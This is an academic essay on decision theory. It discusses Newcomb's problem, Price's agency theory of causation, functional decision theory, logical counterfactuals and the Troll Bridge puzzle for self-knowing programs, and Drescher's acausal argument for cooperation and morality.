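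An objectivist can reply that the move to California, not the policy, would have lengthened his life. Cartwright still traces reliable strategies to facts about the world, such as how the parts of a toaster or a seed work together.

### Saying "Click!" before opening the post

Price and Liu agree that some strategies work and others don't. They object that causal laws can't explain why a strategy works if its working depends on those laws. Cartwright could answer that people often learn that something works before they learn why, but that this doesn't make its working more basic than the cause. This is a good answer when everyone agrees about what works, but sometimes people disagree.

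In 1954, the philosopher Michael Dummett imagined that envelopes never contained a bill when he said "Click!" before opening them, and that after months of this he could find no ordinary explanation. He thought it would then be rational to keep saying "Click!". Price and Liu add a charge of twopence for each "Click!", which turns the case into a Newcomb problem. The envelope either contains a bill already or it doesn't, and either way he saves twopence by keeping quiet.

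Dummett at first called the link "quasi-causation", because he thought causes can't come after their effects. By 1964 he was willing to call such links backwards causation. He thought the action was rational whichever name he used. But if the link is causal, an agent who follows CDT should pay the twopence, so a two-boxer who disagrees has to explain why the link isn't causal.

She could say that causes never come later than their effects, but then she has to explain why somebody who wants fewer bills should care about this rule. Or she could say that paying to say "Click!" is irrational, so it isn't causation, but the irrationality is what she was trying to prove. Price and Liu call this Dummett's Dilemma.

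She will probably appeal to the counterfactual that if he had kept quiet, the envelope would still have contained no bill, and he would have been twopence richer. Dummett replied that such statements only reflect how we use counterfactuals. Price and Liu think Dummett should have said that this counterfactual is false, because if he had kept quiet, somebody would have sent him a bill the day before.

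The two-boxer can fairly point out that nothing else we do seems to affect yesterday's post, and that a few months without bills could be a coincidence. The example is persuasive only if we suppose the pattern would hold up in a deliberate test, with Dummett saying "Click!" on some days and not on others. If it did, it would be less obvious that he had no control over what came in his post.

### A fair coin that usually lands tails

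Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, argues that Lewis already accepted something similar about chance, and that this conflicts with his two-boxing. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on tails | $0 | $50 |

Going by the chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails is worth $25. Satan then tells you, truthfully, that the coin is fair but lands tails about 99% of the time when you bet, whichever side you bet on. Using his figure, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails is worth $49.50.

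Lewis held that a rational person's credence in an outcome should match what she believes its chance to be, a rule he called the Principal Principle. But he made an exception for someone with direct evidence of the outcome, such as from a reliable crystal ball. If the ball shows the coin landing tails, it would be foolish to remain 50% confident of heads. By this standard, you should listen to Satan and bet on tails.

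Now suppose you may also decline to bet, and that the coin lands tails only half the time when you do. Your choice has no effect on the coin, so under CDT you use the same credence in heads for every option. Price takes this credence to be one half, which makes heads the better bet.

Lewis could recommend heads whether or not you may decline the bet, but then he would be ignoring the crystal ball when you have to bet. He could recommend tails in both cases, but this conflicts with CDT when you may decline. Or he could recommend tails when you have to bet and heads when you may decline, but then the right to turn down free money, which nobody would use, would change which bet you should make. Lewis knew such cases were difficult and set them aside, saying he had no firm views about them. Price thinks a two-boxer can't set them aside, because CDT and EDT conflict in them.

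You can avoid this trilemma by considering how likely you are to bet. Since the bet is free, you should be almost certain that you will accept it, so your credence in heads should already be close to 1%. CDT favours tails once you are more than about 34% confident that you will bet. The conflict Price finds in Lewis therefore depends on a claim he argues for later in the paper, that someone who is still deciding has no credence about what she will do.

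Another version avoids the difficulty. An opaque box will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin lands tails at midnight, and nothing if it lands heads. You can take only this box, or also take a clear box containing $1,000. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take one box and heads for 99% of people who take both. Lewis could accept these figures as credences and still deny that you should base your choice on them, since taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 however the coin lands. But he would then have to explain why news from a crystal ball should guide a bet on the coin but not this choice.

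### Causation as expert advice

The philosopher Ned Hall treats crystal balls differently from Lewis. He compares chance to an expert at judging how confident we should be given any evidence. On his view, if the crystal ball shows tails, the chance of heads is no longer one half. He and Lewis disagree about what to call the chance, but they would bet the same way.

Price proposes that causation is an expert too. Its subject is how likely each outcome is given each act, judged from the position of the person deciding. B causally depends on A if an ideal expert in that position would give B a different probability given A. Causal beliefs would then guide an agent's credences about her acts and their outcomes, just as beliefs about chance guide her other credences:

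decision theory using chances = decision theory using credences + the Principal Principle

CDT = EDT + the principle that causal beliefs guide credences in outcomes given acts

In this sense, CDT is related to EDT as chance is to credence. EDT is a rule for acting on the credences you have, and CDT adds advice about what those credences should be.

In Newcomb's problem, we can say that the agent's choice causes the million to be in the box, in which case she should take one box under CDT as well. Or we can keep the ordinary meaning of "cause" and accept that CDT has exceptions. Price thinks the difference is mostly a question of words, since she should take one box either way. He rejects keeping the ordinary meaning while also following CDT without exception. He compares this to insisting on a bet on heads because the coin is fair, despite reliable supernatural evidence that it will land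 tails.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. If the coin is going to land tails, the gambler would do better to change his bet, whereas a two-boxer thinks she would do worse by taking one box. Price replies that she hasn't established this counterfactual. Lewis said that nobody should call something "chance" without showing that knowing about it could constrain rational credence, and Price makes the same demand of causation. Price infers that Lewis couldn't meet this demand, because Lewis called the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers a standoff. But a standoff also means that one-boxers haven't proved that evidence should guide choice.

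Price doesn't think smokers can cause themselves to lack a gene. If a lottery decided who smoked, the people assigned not to smoke would carry the gene as often as the others, so giving up smoking is not a way to avoid cancer in this story. A lottery also separates two kinds of Newcomb problem. A predictor who relies on psychology can't foresee the lottery's result, so people assigned to take one box would not be richer, and Price agrees that an agent facing this predictor should take both. He recommends taking one box only when the predictor is more like a seer, who foresees even random choices. This makes his view easier to accept than one that recommends taking one box in every case.

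Price argues that a smoker who isn't choosing by lottery should still reason as if she were. A bystander can treat her decision as a sign of her genes, but Price says she can't do this while she is making it, because the decision is up to her. If she could learn beforehand about something that supposedly always accompanies her choice, she could check it and then choose the opposite. She therefore can't regard her choice as tied to anything she could have known in advance. Price also doubts that someone who could see into both of Newcomb's boxes could believe the predictor's record and still think she had a choice.

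### Is the agency account circular?

To act is to bring something about, which seems to mean causing it. If so, a theory that explains causation in terms of action is circular. Price's own definition, for example, refers to the value of "bringing it about that A".

Price and Liu accept that a subjectivist can't begin by defining rational action in causal terms, so they use the evidential decision theorist's account, which mentions only credences and values. To explain what is special about action, Price borrows an idea from the philosopher Jenann Ismael. Someone who says "I promise" makes it true that she has promised, so she doesn't need evidence for it. While a person is deciding, her view of what she is about to do is similar. But "makes it true" sounds causal too. The lottery has the same problem, because it is a fair test only if nothing that affects the draw also affects the outcome,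 and Price admits that we can never rule out a hidden common cause.

So the account probably doesn't explain causation in wholly non-causal terms. Objectivists haven't done so either. Cartwright's test for causes refers to other causes, and she says it isn't an analysis. Terence Horgan, who helped devise Moral Twin Earth, also found that the argument for taking both boxes is circular. If you ask a two-boxer why her choice is rational, she says she would have done worse if she had taken only one box, and if you ask why that matters, she gives another counterfactual of the same kind. Price also doesn't need a definition of causation. His challenge to two-boxers requires only that nothing deserves the name "causation" unless we can explain why it guides action in normal cases.

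### Causal decision theory without causes

Collins thinks "causal decision theory" is the wrong name, because the theory differs from evidential decision theory only in how probabilities change when we suppose an act. Evidential decision theory uses conditioning, which rules out the possibilities where the act isn't done and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Causal decision theory uses imaging, which moves the probability of each ruled-out possibility to the most similar possibility where the act is done. The word "causal" comes from a further idea, that imaging gives the probabilities of counterfactuals and that counterfactuals help to explain causation. Collins prefers to say that conditioning is for *updating*, when we receive new information, and imaging is for *supposing*, when we only consider what would be so.

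He can describe the difference without mentioning causes. Sliding is *linear*, which means that we can combine two opinions before or after revising them and get the same result. Suppose you give equal weight to two advisers on Newcomb's problem. Mia is certain that you will take one box and that it holds the million. Tom is certain that that box is empty, and 99% sure that you will take both. If you take one box and each adviser revises separately, Mia still thinks the million is there and Tom still thinks it isn't, so your combined credence is 50%. Combining their opinions first and then sliding the mud also gives 50%. Combining them first and then wiping gives 99%, because taking one box is strong evidence that Mia was right.

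If Collins is correct, someone can follow CDT without having any theory of causation. But when we suppose an act, probability moves to the nearest worlds where it is performed, so CDT's advice depends on which worlds count as nearest. Renaming the theory doesn't settle what we should hold fixed in ranking them, and not everyone has to accept Lewis's ranking. Someone who agreed with Price about the seer could say that the nearest world where you take one box contains the million, and CDT would then favour taking one box.

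### Whose point of view?

Price argues that causation can partly reflect an agent's point of view without making the better option vary from one agent to another. Two doctors with different evidence may disagree about whether drug C works, but both are trying to match the judgment of an expert who has all the relevant evidence, so they can't both be right. He also accepts that there were causes before there were agents, just as Lewis thought there were chances before any creature had credences. On this view, drug C would have been the best drug for the patient whatever the doctor believed.

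On Price's account, causation reflects the point of view of anyone who is deciding. No human can predict her own choice while she is making it, and we can usually find out about the past before we act but not about the future. By the same reasoning, a creature that could consult the future but not the past would think its choices caused earlier events. It might then disagree with us about which options are better, but two humans wouldn't have this reason to disagree with each other.

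Price's proposal also gives evidential decision theorists a reply to Ahmed and Spencer's argument against combining evidential decision theory (EDT) with objective value. That argument requires an agent who is certain that X is better than Y but thinks choosing Y is a sign that she is in a richer world. If a rational agent's credences about outcomes given her acts must follow her causal beliefs, as Price proposes, no rational agent is ever in this position. But EDT doesn't include that requirement, so an evidential decision theorist would have to add it.

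The agent's point of view is harder to share with the friend who can see into the opaque box and hopes that she will take both boxes. On Price's account, the contents can depend on her choice only if she couldn't have known them in advance, even in principle. If she could have asked her friend, this condition fails, and she should take both boxes. If she couldn't, Price can say that her point of view is what counts, because she is making the decision. But then she should leave behind $1,000 that, from her friend's point of view, she could take without losing anything.

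## Are counterfactuals about one's own decision discovered or constructed?

Price and the causal decision theorists disagree about what depends on an agent's choice, but both have to suppose that she makes a choice she doesn't in fact make. That supposition is hard to make sense of if the agent is a computer program. A fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible output, just as 6288 + 1048 has only one answer. Supposing that it chose otherwise therefore requires a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation had a different output.

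Researchers who study how to design reasoning machines ran into this problem because such a machine may know its own code. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the difficulties, contrasts an agent that is part of its environment with the agent in traditional models, which acts on its environment from outside. Those models treat the environment as a function from actions to results, so the agent can enter each action and read off the result. An agent inside its environment has no such function to use, because its own action is one of the facts about that environment.

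Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, and decides by looking for proofs about what each action would get it. If it is going to take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, where an "if" statement with a false first half is always true. A program that proved this before anything else would take the $5, and taking it would make the statement true. *Troll Bridge*, an essay on a related puzzle, calls such proofs spurious. The program hasn't made a logical mistake, but the proof doesn't show what it would have got by taking the $10.

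### Choosing the output of a function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposes that an agent should think of her decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In the paper's terms, when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

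Subjunctive dependence includes ordinary causal dependence but not mere correlation. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator shows, what she writes depends on the sum the calculator works out. But if that calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the Tokyo one's colour. Subjunctive dependence is narrower than Drescher's subjunctive relation, which he applied to the state of the universe a billion years ago.

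According to functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should maximise:

FEV(A) = Σ C(F = A □→ O) × V(O)

F is the output of her decision function in her present situation. This is the formula for causal expected value, except that she supposes that the function outputs A, where a causal decision theorist supposes only that she does A. In Newcomb's problem, she reasons as follows:

1. The predictor worked out what I would do by modelling how I decide, so his prediction and my action both depend on the same function.
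2. If the function outputs "one box", I take one box, and he has probably filled it. If he is right 99% of the time, this is worth 990,000.
3. If it outputs "two boxes", I take both, and he has probably left the opaque box empty. This is worth 11,000.
4. So the function outputs "one box".

These are the same figures as under EDT, but the two theories disagree about the smoker whose gene causes both her craving and her cancer. The gene doesn't model how she decides, so supposing that her function outputs "smoke" doesn't change her risk of cancer, and she should smoke.

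Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by imagining a causal decision theorist who can sign two binding contracts. The first commits her to taking one box and takes effect before the prediction. The second commits her to not smoking. She would sign the first because it would make the predictor likely to fill the box, but refuse the second because it would not affect the gene. The two cases therefore differ in a way that matters to her before the prediction, though she can still deny that the difference matters afterwards.

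### A million dollars in plain sight

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that functional decision theory (FDT) gives "insane recommendations". In one of his cases, both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor is very good but has made mistakes before. You can see $1,000 in the left box and $1,000,000 in the right one. You will certainly get $1,001,000 if you take both and $1,000,000 if you take only the right one. According to FDT, you should take only the right one.

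The calculation in Yudkowsky and Soares shows how this happens. In their version, the predictor fills the right box if he expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. An agent who sees both boxes full still counts the chance of finding the right box empty when she calculates the expected value of each choice. If she supposes that her function, given that sight, outputs "one box", she has a 99% chance of finding the million and a 1% chance of finding the right box empty and taking both, for an expected $990,010. If she supposes that it outputs "two boxes", she expects $11,000, because she would probably have found the right box empty.

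Schwarz's case of blackmail has the same structure. A blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1, and you are certain that nothing like this will happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because a person who would refuse is less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed and can't now choose not to be.

Defenders of FDT reply that he should evaluate the procedure that leads to the act, not the act by itself. Stephen Casper, quoted in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, says that decision theory is about "what type of source code you should be running". About 990 of every 1,000 people who would leave the $1,000 find the million, compared with only about 10 of every 1,000 who would take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a good decision theory should recommend its own use, whereas a causal decision theorist who expects to face predictors would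 want to become a different sort of agent.

This is a good reason to want to be someone who leaves the $1,000, but Schwarz can agree and still say that leaving the money is a mistake. He accepts that selfish people who follow FDT often do better on average, because they get into better situations. He would rather compare how people do once they are in the same situation, however they got there, and in that comparison the two-boxer is always $1,000 ahead. He admits that he can't prove this is the right comparison.

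He also doubts that FDT evaluates the agent's own procedure. Suppose you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, although your decision can't affect whether you were born. A reader objected that the story involves an endless line of miserable ancestors who all followed FDT, which is impossible. But Schwarz's example requires only a significant probability that one father reasoned as you do.

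### What would follow from an impossible output?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an agent's hypothetical situations are tools, like notes on scratch paper, and not possible worlds that exist independently of her mind, which suggests that she constructs them. But she needs a diagram of what depends on her function's output, and they say that FDT works only if this diagram is accurate, which suggests that there is something to discover. They have no method for working out the diagram, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

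Schwarz explains why the problem is difficult. Mathematicians often suppose something false to refute it, as when they derive a contradiction from the supposition that there is a largest prime number. They accept whatever follows from the supposition, and in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. If an agent supposed in this way that her function had a different output, she could conclude that the second box would be empty, that it would hold a million, and that it would hold a round square. She also has to decide what else to keep the same, such as whether FDT would still give its usual answers to other problems if it gave a different answer to one.

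Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, though it may well be true. The comparison is reassuring only while nobody knows whether the conjecture is true. An agent who follows FDT is almost certain that she will take one box, but she still has to consider what would happen if her function output "two boxes".

They also argue that causal decision theorists have the same problem. They say that imagining the act changing while the prediction stays the same is like imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Schwarz replies that when he supposes that you take one box, he also supposes that your decision function outputs "one box", but not that this changes yesterday's prediction. This is possible because the predictor can be wrong.

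### Forgetting what you know about yourself

Schwarz asks why an agent couldn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses A. This could easily have been true, so supposing it doesn't require her to imagine false mathematics. The blogger Chris Leong had a similar idea in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. FDT has the agent suppose that a function f has an output it doesn't have. Leong instead looks for a slightly different function that has that output and substitutes it for f everywhere, including in the predictor's model. He calls a consistent story of this kind a raw counterfactual.

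Sometimes only one story is consistent with what an agent knows. If the predictor is perfect and she can see the million, then she will take one box, and she has nothing left to decide. Leong proposes erasing some of her information. If she forgets what she will do and that she has seen the million, two stories are possible. In one, she sees a million, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. So taking one box is better.

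An agent can erase too much of what she knows. Suppose that people who take one box later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, while people who take both later choose between nothing and $10,000,000. If the agent erases her knowledge that she prefers more money to less, she can't tell what taking both boxes would lead to. Leong therefore compares whole plans, and the best plan is to take both boxes and then the $10,000,000.

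But it isn't clear how to decide which information to erase. If she forgets that she has seen the million, she should take one box. If the predictor is fallible and she can therefore remember seeing it, Schwarz's reasoning applies and she should take both. Leong says that she should forget only what doesn't affect the outcome, but the two sides disagree about whether seeing the million matters. So erasure seems to be a way of stating a view about which counterfactuals are right, not an independent reason for it.

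Leong later gave up looking for a foundation outside counterfactual reasoning. He came to think that people construct counterfactuals for particular purposes, and that no single kind is correct for every purpose. In *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, he repeats his claim that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective. For instance, if we say that creatures use counterfactuals because they do better with them than they *would* without them, we have used another counterfactual. Price's account of causation has a similar circularity.

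Leong doesn't think this makes argument pointless. He considers Casper's case for FDT, which imagines a programmer outside the universe who uses CDT to choose the code for an agent inside it, and who would choose FDT. If we then reject CDT, we seem to lose our reason for trusting her choice. Leong sees the argument as a step towards reflective equilibrium, in which we start from whatever we already accept and adjust our principles and judgments until they fit together.

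This is reasonable, but the result depends on where we imagine the programmer. If she chooses the code before any predictions are made, she will want an agent who takes one box. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, a causal decision theorist inside the universe who could rewrite herself would keep using CDT for predictions already made. People who start from CDT could therefore reach equilibrium without accepting FDT.

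### The troll bridge

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, thinks counterfactuals have to be separate from evidence, even if the two nearly always agree. He relies on a puzzle described in *Troll Bridge*, which credits the main results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or wade through a stream for a payoff of 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if and only if the agent crosses because its reasoning is unsound.

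The agent reasons using the standard axioms of arithmetic. It takes the action for which it can prove the best result, and it knows its own code. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if I can prove S, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be "if I cross, I get −10". The agent reasons:

1. Suppose I can prove S, and I cross anyway.
2. My code makes me cross only if I have also proved that crossing gets me something better than −10.
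3. Then I have proved two things that contradict each other, so my reasoning is unsound.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove S, S is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove S.

The agent takes the stream because it is certain that the bridge *would* explode. This is stronger than doubting that its own logic is sound, which might reasonably lead an agent to avoid the bridge. A version of the argument also applies to agents that use probabilities and follow EDT. Such an agent refuses to cross even if the explosion lowers its utility by only 0.000001 and it thinks its reasoning is almost certainly sound. According to *Troll Bridge*, one kind of learning agent might cross safely many times, then discover the proof and never cross again.

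The mistake resembles the smoker's in EDT, because the agent treats crossing as evidence that something is wrong with itself. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane, since an agent that proves its own reasoning sound really is unsound. The reply compares the case to chess. A player has to work out what a move leads to in order to find out whether it is bad. If she starts by assuming that she would only make the move if she had gone mad, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move.

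In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski compares counterfactuals to probabilities. The rules of probability exclude incoherent combinations of beliefs but don't determine what anyone should believe about a particular coin. Perhaps counterfactuals likewise have only a few rules, and within them an agent may choose her counterfactuals freely. One rule is that if she takes an action, what she thought would happen if she took it must match what does happen.

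Demski thinks this view allows too much, because it permits taking both boxes. His example is a repeated Newcomb problem in which the small box holds $1, and the large one holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box. Let P be her credence that she will take only the large box.

| | If she takes one box | If she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Causal hypothesis | 10 × P | 1 + 10 × P |
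| Logical hypothesis | 10 | 1 |

Suppose she takes one box and gets $10. According to the causal hypothesis, she would have got $11 by taking both, and according to the logical one, $1. She can't check, because she didn't take both. If she takes both next time and gets $1, the hypotheses differ on what she would have got by taking one, and again she can't check. However often she plays, a causal decision theorist can accept every result.

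If we scored the hypotheses with bets that we cancel whenever the agent doesn't take the action in question, experience would favour the logical hypothesis, because someone betting on the causal hypothesis would lose money whenever the agent was unsure what she would do. But this scoring assumes that only predictions about actions she actually takes should count, and a two-boxer has no reason to accept that.

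Demski's main argument against her is that she is open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss, if her counterfactual expectations differ from her evidential ones. Since evidential reasoning fails at the troll bridge, he proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in practice without the agent calculating one from the other. At the bridge, her expectation for crossing would be 10 by either method. When she supposes that she has proved S, her evidential expectation falls but her counterfactual one doesn't have to. She could then cross for a good reason, so step 2 fails, and there is no proof that crossing is bad.

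This blocks the argument, but Demski says he hasn't constructed a theory that works this way. He gives an example in which the two expectations happen to agree, but doesn't yet explain what would make them agree in general. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider when an agent would preserve its own properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Such results could show that an agent would keep its way of deciding. But an agent might also keep a bad way of deciding if it used the same mistaken counterfactuals to judge the alternatives.

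### Learning which world you are in

The blogger Shminux thinks we don't need counterfactuals about our own decisions. In *Decisions are not about changing the world*, he argues that a decision only reveals which possible world is actual. He compares us to passengers turning a steering wheel that isn't connected to anything. To solve a decision problem, we list the possible worlds and see which kind of agent does best. With a perfect predictor, someone who takes one box gets $1,000,000 and someone who takes both gets $1,000, but nobody gets $1,001,000 in any possible world.

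A commenter objected that real steering wheels do steer cars, and that we say a driverless car decided to brake. This seems right. If a car turns because a computation compared two routes, the computation is still the reason the car turned, even if we call it a discovery.

Listing possible worlds doesn't avoid the dispute about counterfactuals either. Shminux concludes that people should smoke if a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, but to get this result he has to compare smokers and non-smokers who are equally likely to have the lesion. If he used the actual rates of the lesion, the non-smokers would do better, because far fewer of them have it. But in Newcomb's problem, he lets the contents of the box vary with the choice. Treating the two cases differently needs a justification, which a list of possible worlds doesn't provide.

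### "Could", "option" and "control"

This work gives a fairly clear sense in which a program with only one possible output can have several options. Its options are the outputs it compares before it knows which one it will give, much as in Drescher's account of choice. Whether the program "could" have done something then depends partly on how much somebody knows, since someone who had already run the code would see only one possible output.

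"Control" is less clear. In FDT, an agent controls whatever depends on her decision function, so it matters how a predictor makes his predictions. She should take one box if he models her reasoning, but both if he is equally accurate and only checks a gene, because then his prediction, like the smoker's cancer, doesn't depend on her decision function. Price also thinks the method matters, but he recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on psychology. The agent at the troll bridge goes further and reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

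The theory also needs a rule for when two people compute the same function. Calculators can differ in design and still do the same sum, but people who reach the same decision rarely reason in exactly the same way. The voter in the earlier example thinks that 1 or 2% of her candidate's supporters will decide as she does, for the same reasons. She controls only one vote if her function includes every detail of how she thinks, since nobody else computes it, but she may control thousands if it includes only the main considerations. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that people who follow FDT will form successful voting coalitions, but how many votes each of them controls depends on how we describe what they have in common.

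## Can acausal reasoning give everyone a reason to be moral?

A voter's decision may be evidence of how thousands of like-minded people will vote. Her decision to treat other people well may likewise be evidence of how others will treat her. In *Good and Real*, Drescher builds a theory of ethics on this idea. He tries to derive an "ought" from an "is" by showing that people should sometimes make sacrifices to help others, given only what they want and how choice works. If he succeeds, even somebody who cares only about herself has a reason to be moral, and nobody has to explain why a stance-independent goodness would matter to her.

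In the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, the argument has three steps:

1. You should take one box in Newcomb's problem, because it can make sense to act for the sake of something your act doesn't cause.
2. For the same reason, you should cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma with somebody who reasons as you do.
3. You should also help people who will never help you, because other people in your position are making the same choice about you.

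### Cooperating once with a stranger

Drescher's two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect" without communicating. They will never play again, and each cares only about her own winnings:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $99 | $0 |
| You defect | $100 | $1 |

Let q be your credence that the other player will cooperate. Your choice has no effect on hers, so:

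CEV(cooperate) = q × 99 + (1 − q) × 0 = 99q

CEV(defect) = q × 100 + (1 − q) × 1 = 99q + 1

According to CDT, you should defect whatever q is. For the evidential calculation, let m be the probability that her choice matches yours, whichever you make:

EEV(cooperate) = m × 99 + (1 − m) × 0 = 99m

EEV(defect) = m × 1 + (1 − m) × 100 = 100 − 99m

Cooperating is better when m is above 100/198, or about 0.505. The threshold is low because defecting gains little in this game. With the prison sentences in the earlier example of psychological twins, a match has to be more than two-thirds likely.

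Drescher stipulates that both players will find the correct answer and that each knows this about the other, so his case doesn't rest on statistics. You can then reason that if you were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do, so the other player would cooperate too. He compares this to predicting someone's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself.

Drescher's comparison with addition doesn't fully support his argument. Doing a sum tells you what another person will write, but you can't raise her answer by writing down a bigger number. If a competent adder wrote 14 for 8 + 5, we would conclude that she had made a mistake, not that everyone else would write 14 too. Two causal decision theorists can agree that they will both find the correct answer, and think the correct answer is to defect. When they suppose that one of them cooperates, they suppose that she makes a mistake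 and the other still defects. Drescher has to suppose instead that the correct answer is different, which is the kind of logical counterfactual that Yudkowsky and Soares couldn't explain either.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who introduced the term "superrationality" for this kind of cooperation in 1983, noticed the difficulty. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) quotes him as saying that schoolchildren figure out what 507 divided by 13 is rather than choose it. Hofstadter preferred to say that if reasoning leads him to cooperate, it will lead every other rational player to cooperate too. A causal decision theorist can accept that, because it leaves open whether reasoning does lead to cooperation.

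### Is the Prisoner's Dilemma a Newcomb problem?

A reader who takes one box in Newcomb's problem may still not want to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, so it matters how alike the two problems are. Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that they are the same problem and differ only in inessential details. In his version, each prisoner may take a visible $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the *other* prisoner leaves his $1,000 behind. The other prisoner's choice takes the place of the prediction. Lewis, a two-boxer, thought both should take the $1,000.

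Sobel replied in 1985 that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are Newcomb problems. Woodward (2006) rejected Lewis's claim in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*. Sobel's position seems right, because the other prisoner can stand in for a predictor only if your choice is evidence about his, and between strangers it may not be.

On the forum LessWrong, readers of Drescher's book raised a further difference, in incentives. In Newcomb's problem, the agent by assumption can't fool the predictor, and he gains nothing by fooling her. But a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Each player therefore has a reason to seem like someone whose choice will match the other's, and then to defect.

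One reply was that we could count looking for a safe way to defect as a kind of defection. If your reasoning leads you to look for a loophole, anyone who thinks as you do will look for one too, so you should expect to meet a defector. This is a good answer for near-copies, but it helps less against a player who is cleverer than you or has reasons you haven't thought of, and we seldom know that we aren't facing such a player.

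People may also find cooperation attractive because real-life versions of the game usually repeat. According to *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas* (2022), one-boxers are right about a game that repeats indefinitely and causal decision theorists are right about a game played once. In a repeated game, cooperating today can cause the other player to cooperate tomorrow. Drescher stipulates that this can't happen in his game, but our intuitions about it may still come from dealing with people we will meet again.

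### People who reason differently

Drescher's players are perfectly rational and know this about each other. He hopes that a weaker link between ordinary people's choices would still justify cooperation, but he knows of no satisfactory treatment of the question and leaves it open.

A game in Oesterheld, adapted from Hofstadter, lets us calculate how strong the link between players' choices must be. Twenty people receive the same letter. Each cooperator gives each of the other 19 players $2, and each defector gets $5. If everyone cooperates, each receives $38, and if everyone defects, each receives $5. An evidential reasoner should cooperate only if cooperating raises the number of others she expects to cooperate by more than 2.5. This means the probability she assigns to each of them cooperating must rise by about 13 percentage points on average. Near-copies would easily meet this threshold,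 but it is high for strangers. When Hofstadter tried a similar game on twenty friends and colleagues, they thought carefully about the same letter, but 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

The link also depends on why somebody cooperates. If you cooperate because the superrational argument persuades you, you learn nothing about what people who reject it will do. Oesterheld imagines playing against 19 people who make fun of superrationality whenever they can, and thinks cooperating with them would be fruitless. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) describes a mystical brand that compels its bearers to cooperate with each other. Bearers of brand X need not cooperate with bearers of brand Y, even if the brands are otherwise identical. Armstrong adds that cooperating with a causal decision theorist would be foolish, because they wouldn't cooperate in return. But morality as most people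 understand it doesn't permit us to cheat people because they have a different decision theory.

Acausal reasoning does rule out the crudest special pleading. In another of Oesterheld's examples, a player called Dennis would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He likes this rule because it benefits him, and another player, Dana, has the same sort of reason to like a rule that exempts Dana. If Dennis exempts himself, he should expect the others to exempt themselves too.

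This is close to Kant's categorical imperative, the rule to act only on principles we could will everyone to follow. Kant's readers have long struggled to say which principle a person is acting on. Someone who breaks a promise might be acting on "break promises" or on "break promises to save a life". Oesterheld says correlations between choices are equally hard to identify in practice, but he thinks a full theory of reasoning and decision would determine them. Even then, the answer would probably depend on the probabilities an agent starts with, so two reasonable people might disagree about whose choices match theirs.

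### Helping after you have already benefited

In the third step, the person you help and the person who helps you are different people. Suppose you stop for a stranded driver you will never see again. Your decision is symmetric to that of another driver who may one day find you stranded. Drescher thinks the reasoning applies even when you already know that others have helped you. He bases this on Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where he accepts FDT's conclusion that you should leave the $1,000 even though you can see the $1 million in the other box.

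In Drescher's version, the predictor decides whether to fill the larger box by simulating what you would do if you saw it full. If you were to take both boxes, the earlier state of the universe would have been one that leads you to take both when you see a million, just as the ancient past would have been different if Drescher had lowered his hand. The predictor would have found this out and left the box empty, even though it is in fact full and can't change. Drescher concedes that he can't argue decisively for such a counterintuitive claim in a short talk.

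EDT doesn't support him here, because taking both boxes has the higher news value once you have seen the money. The same is true of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma if you know that the other player has cooperated, since you get $100 by defecting and $99 by cooperating. Cooperating has the higher news value only if it raises your confidence that she cooperates by at least 1/99, and it can't do that when you already know she has. The threshold of 0.505 is therefore irrelevant to the third step. Yet much of morality concerns cases like this, since most of us owe something to people who have already done their part.

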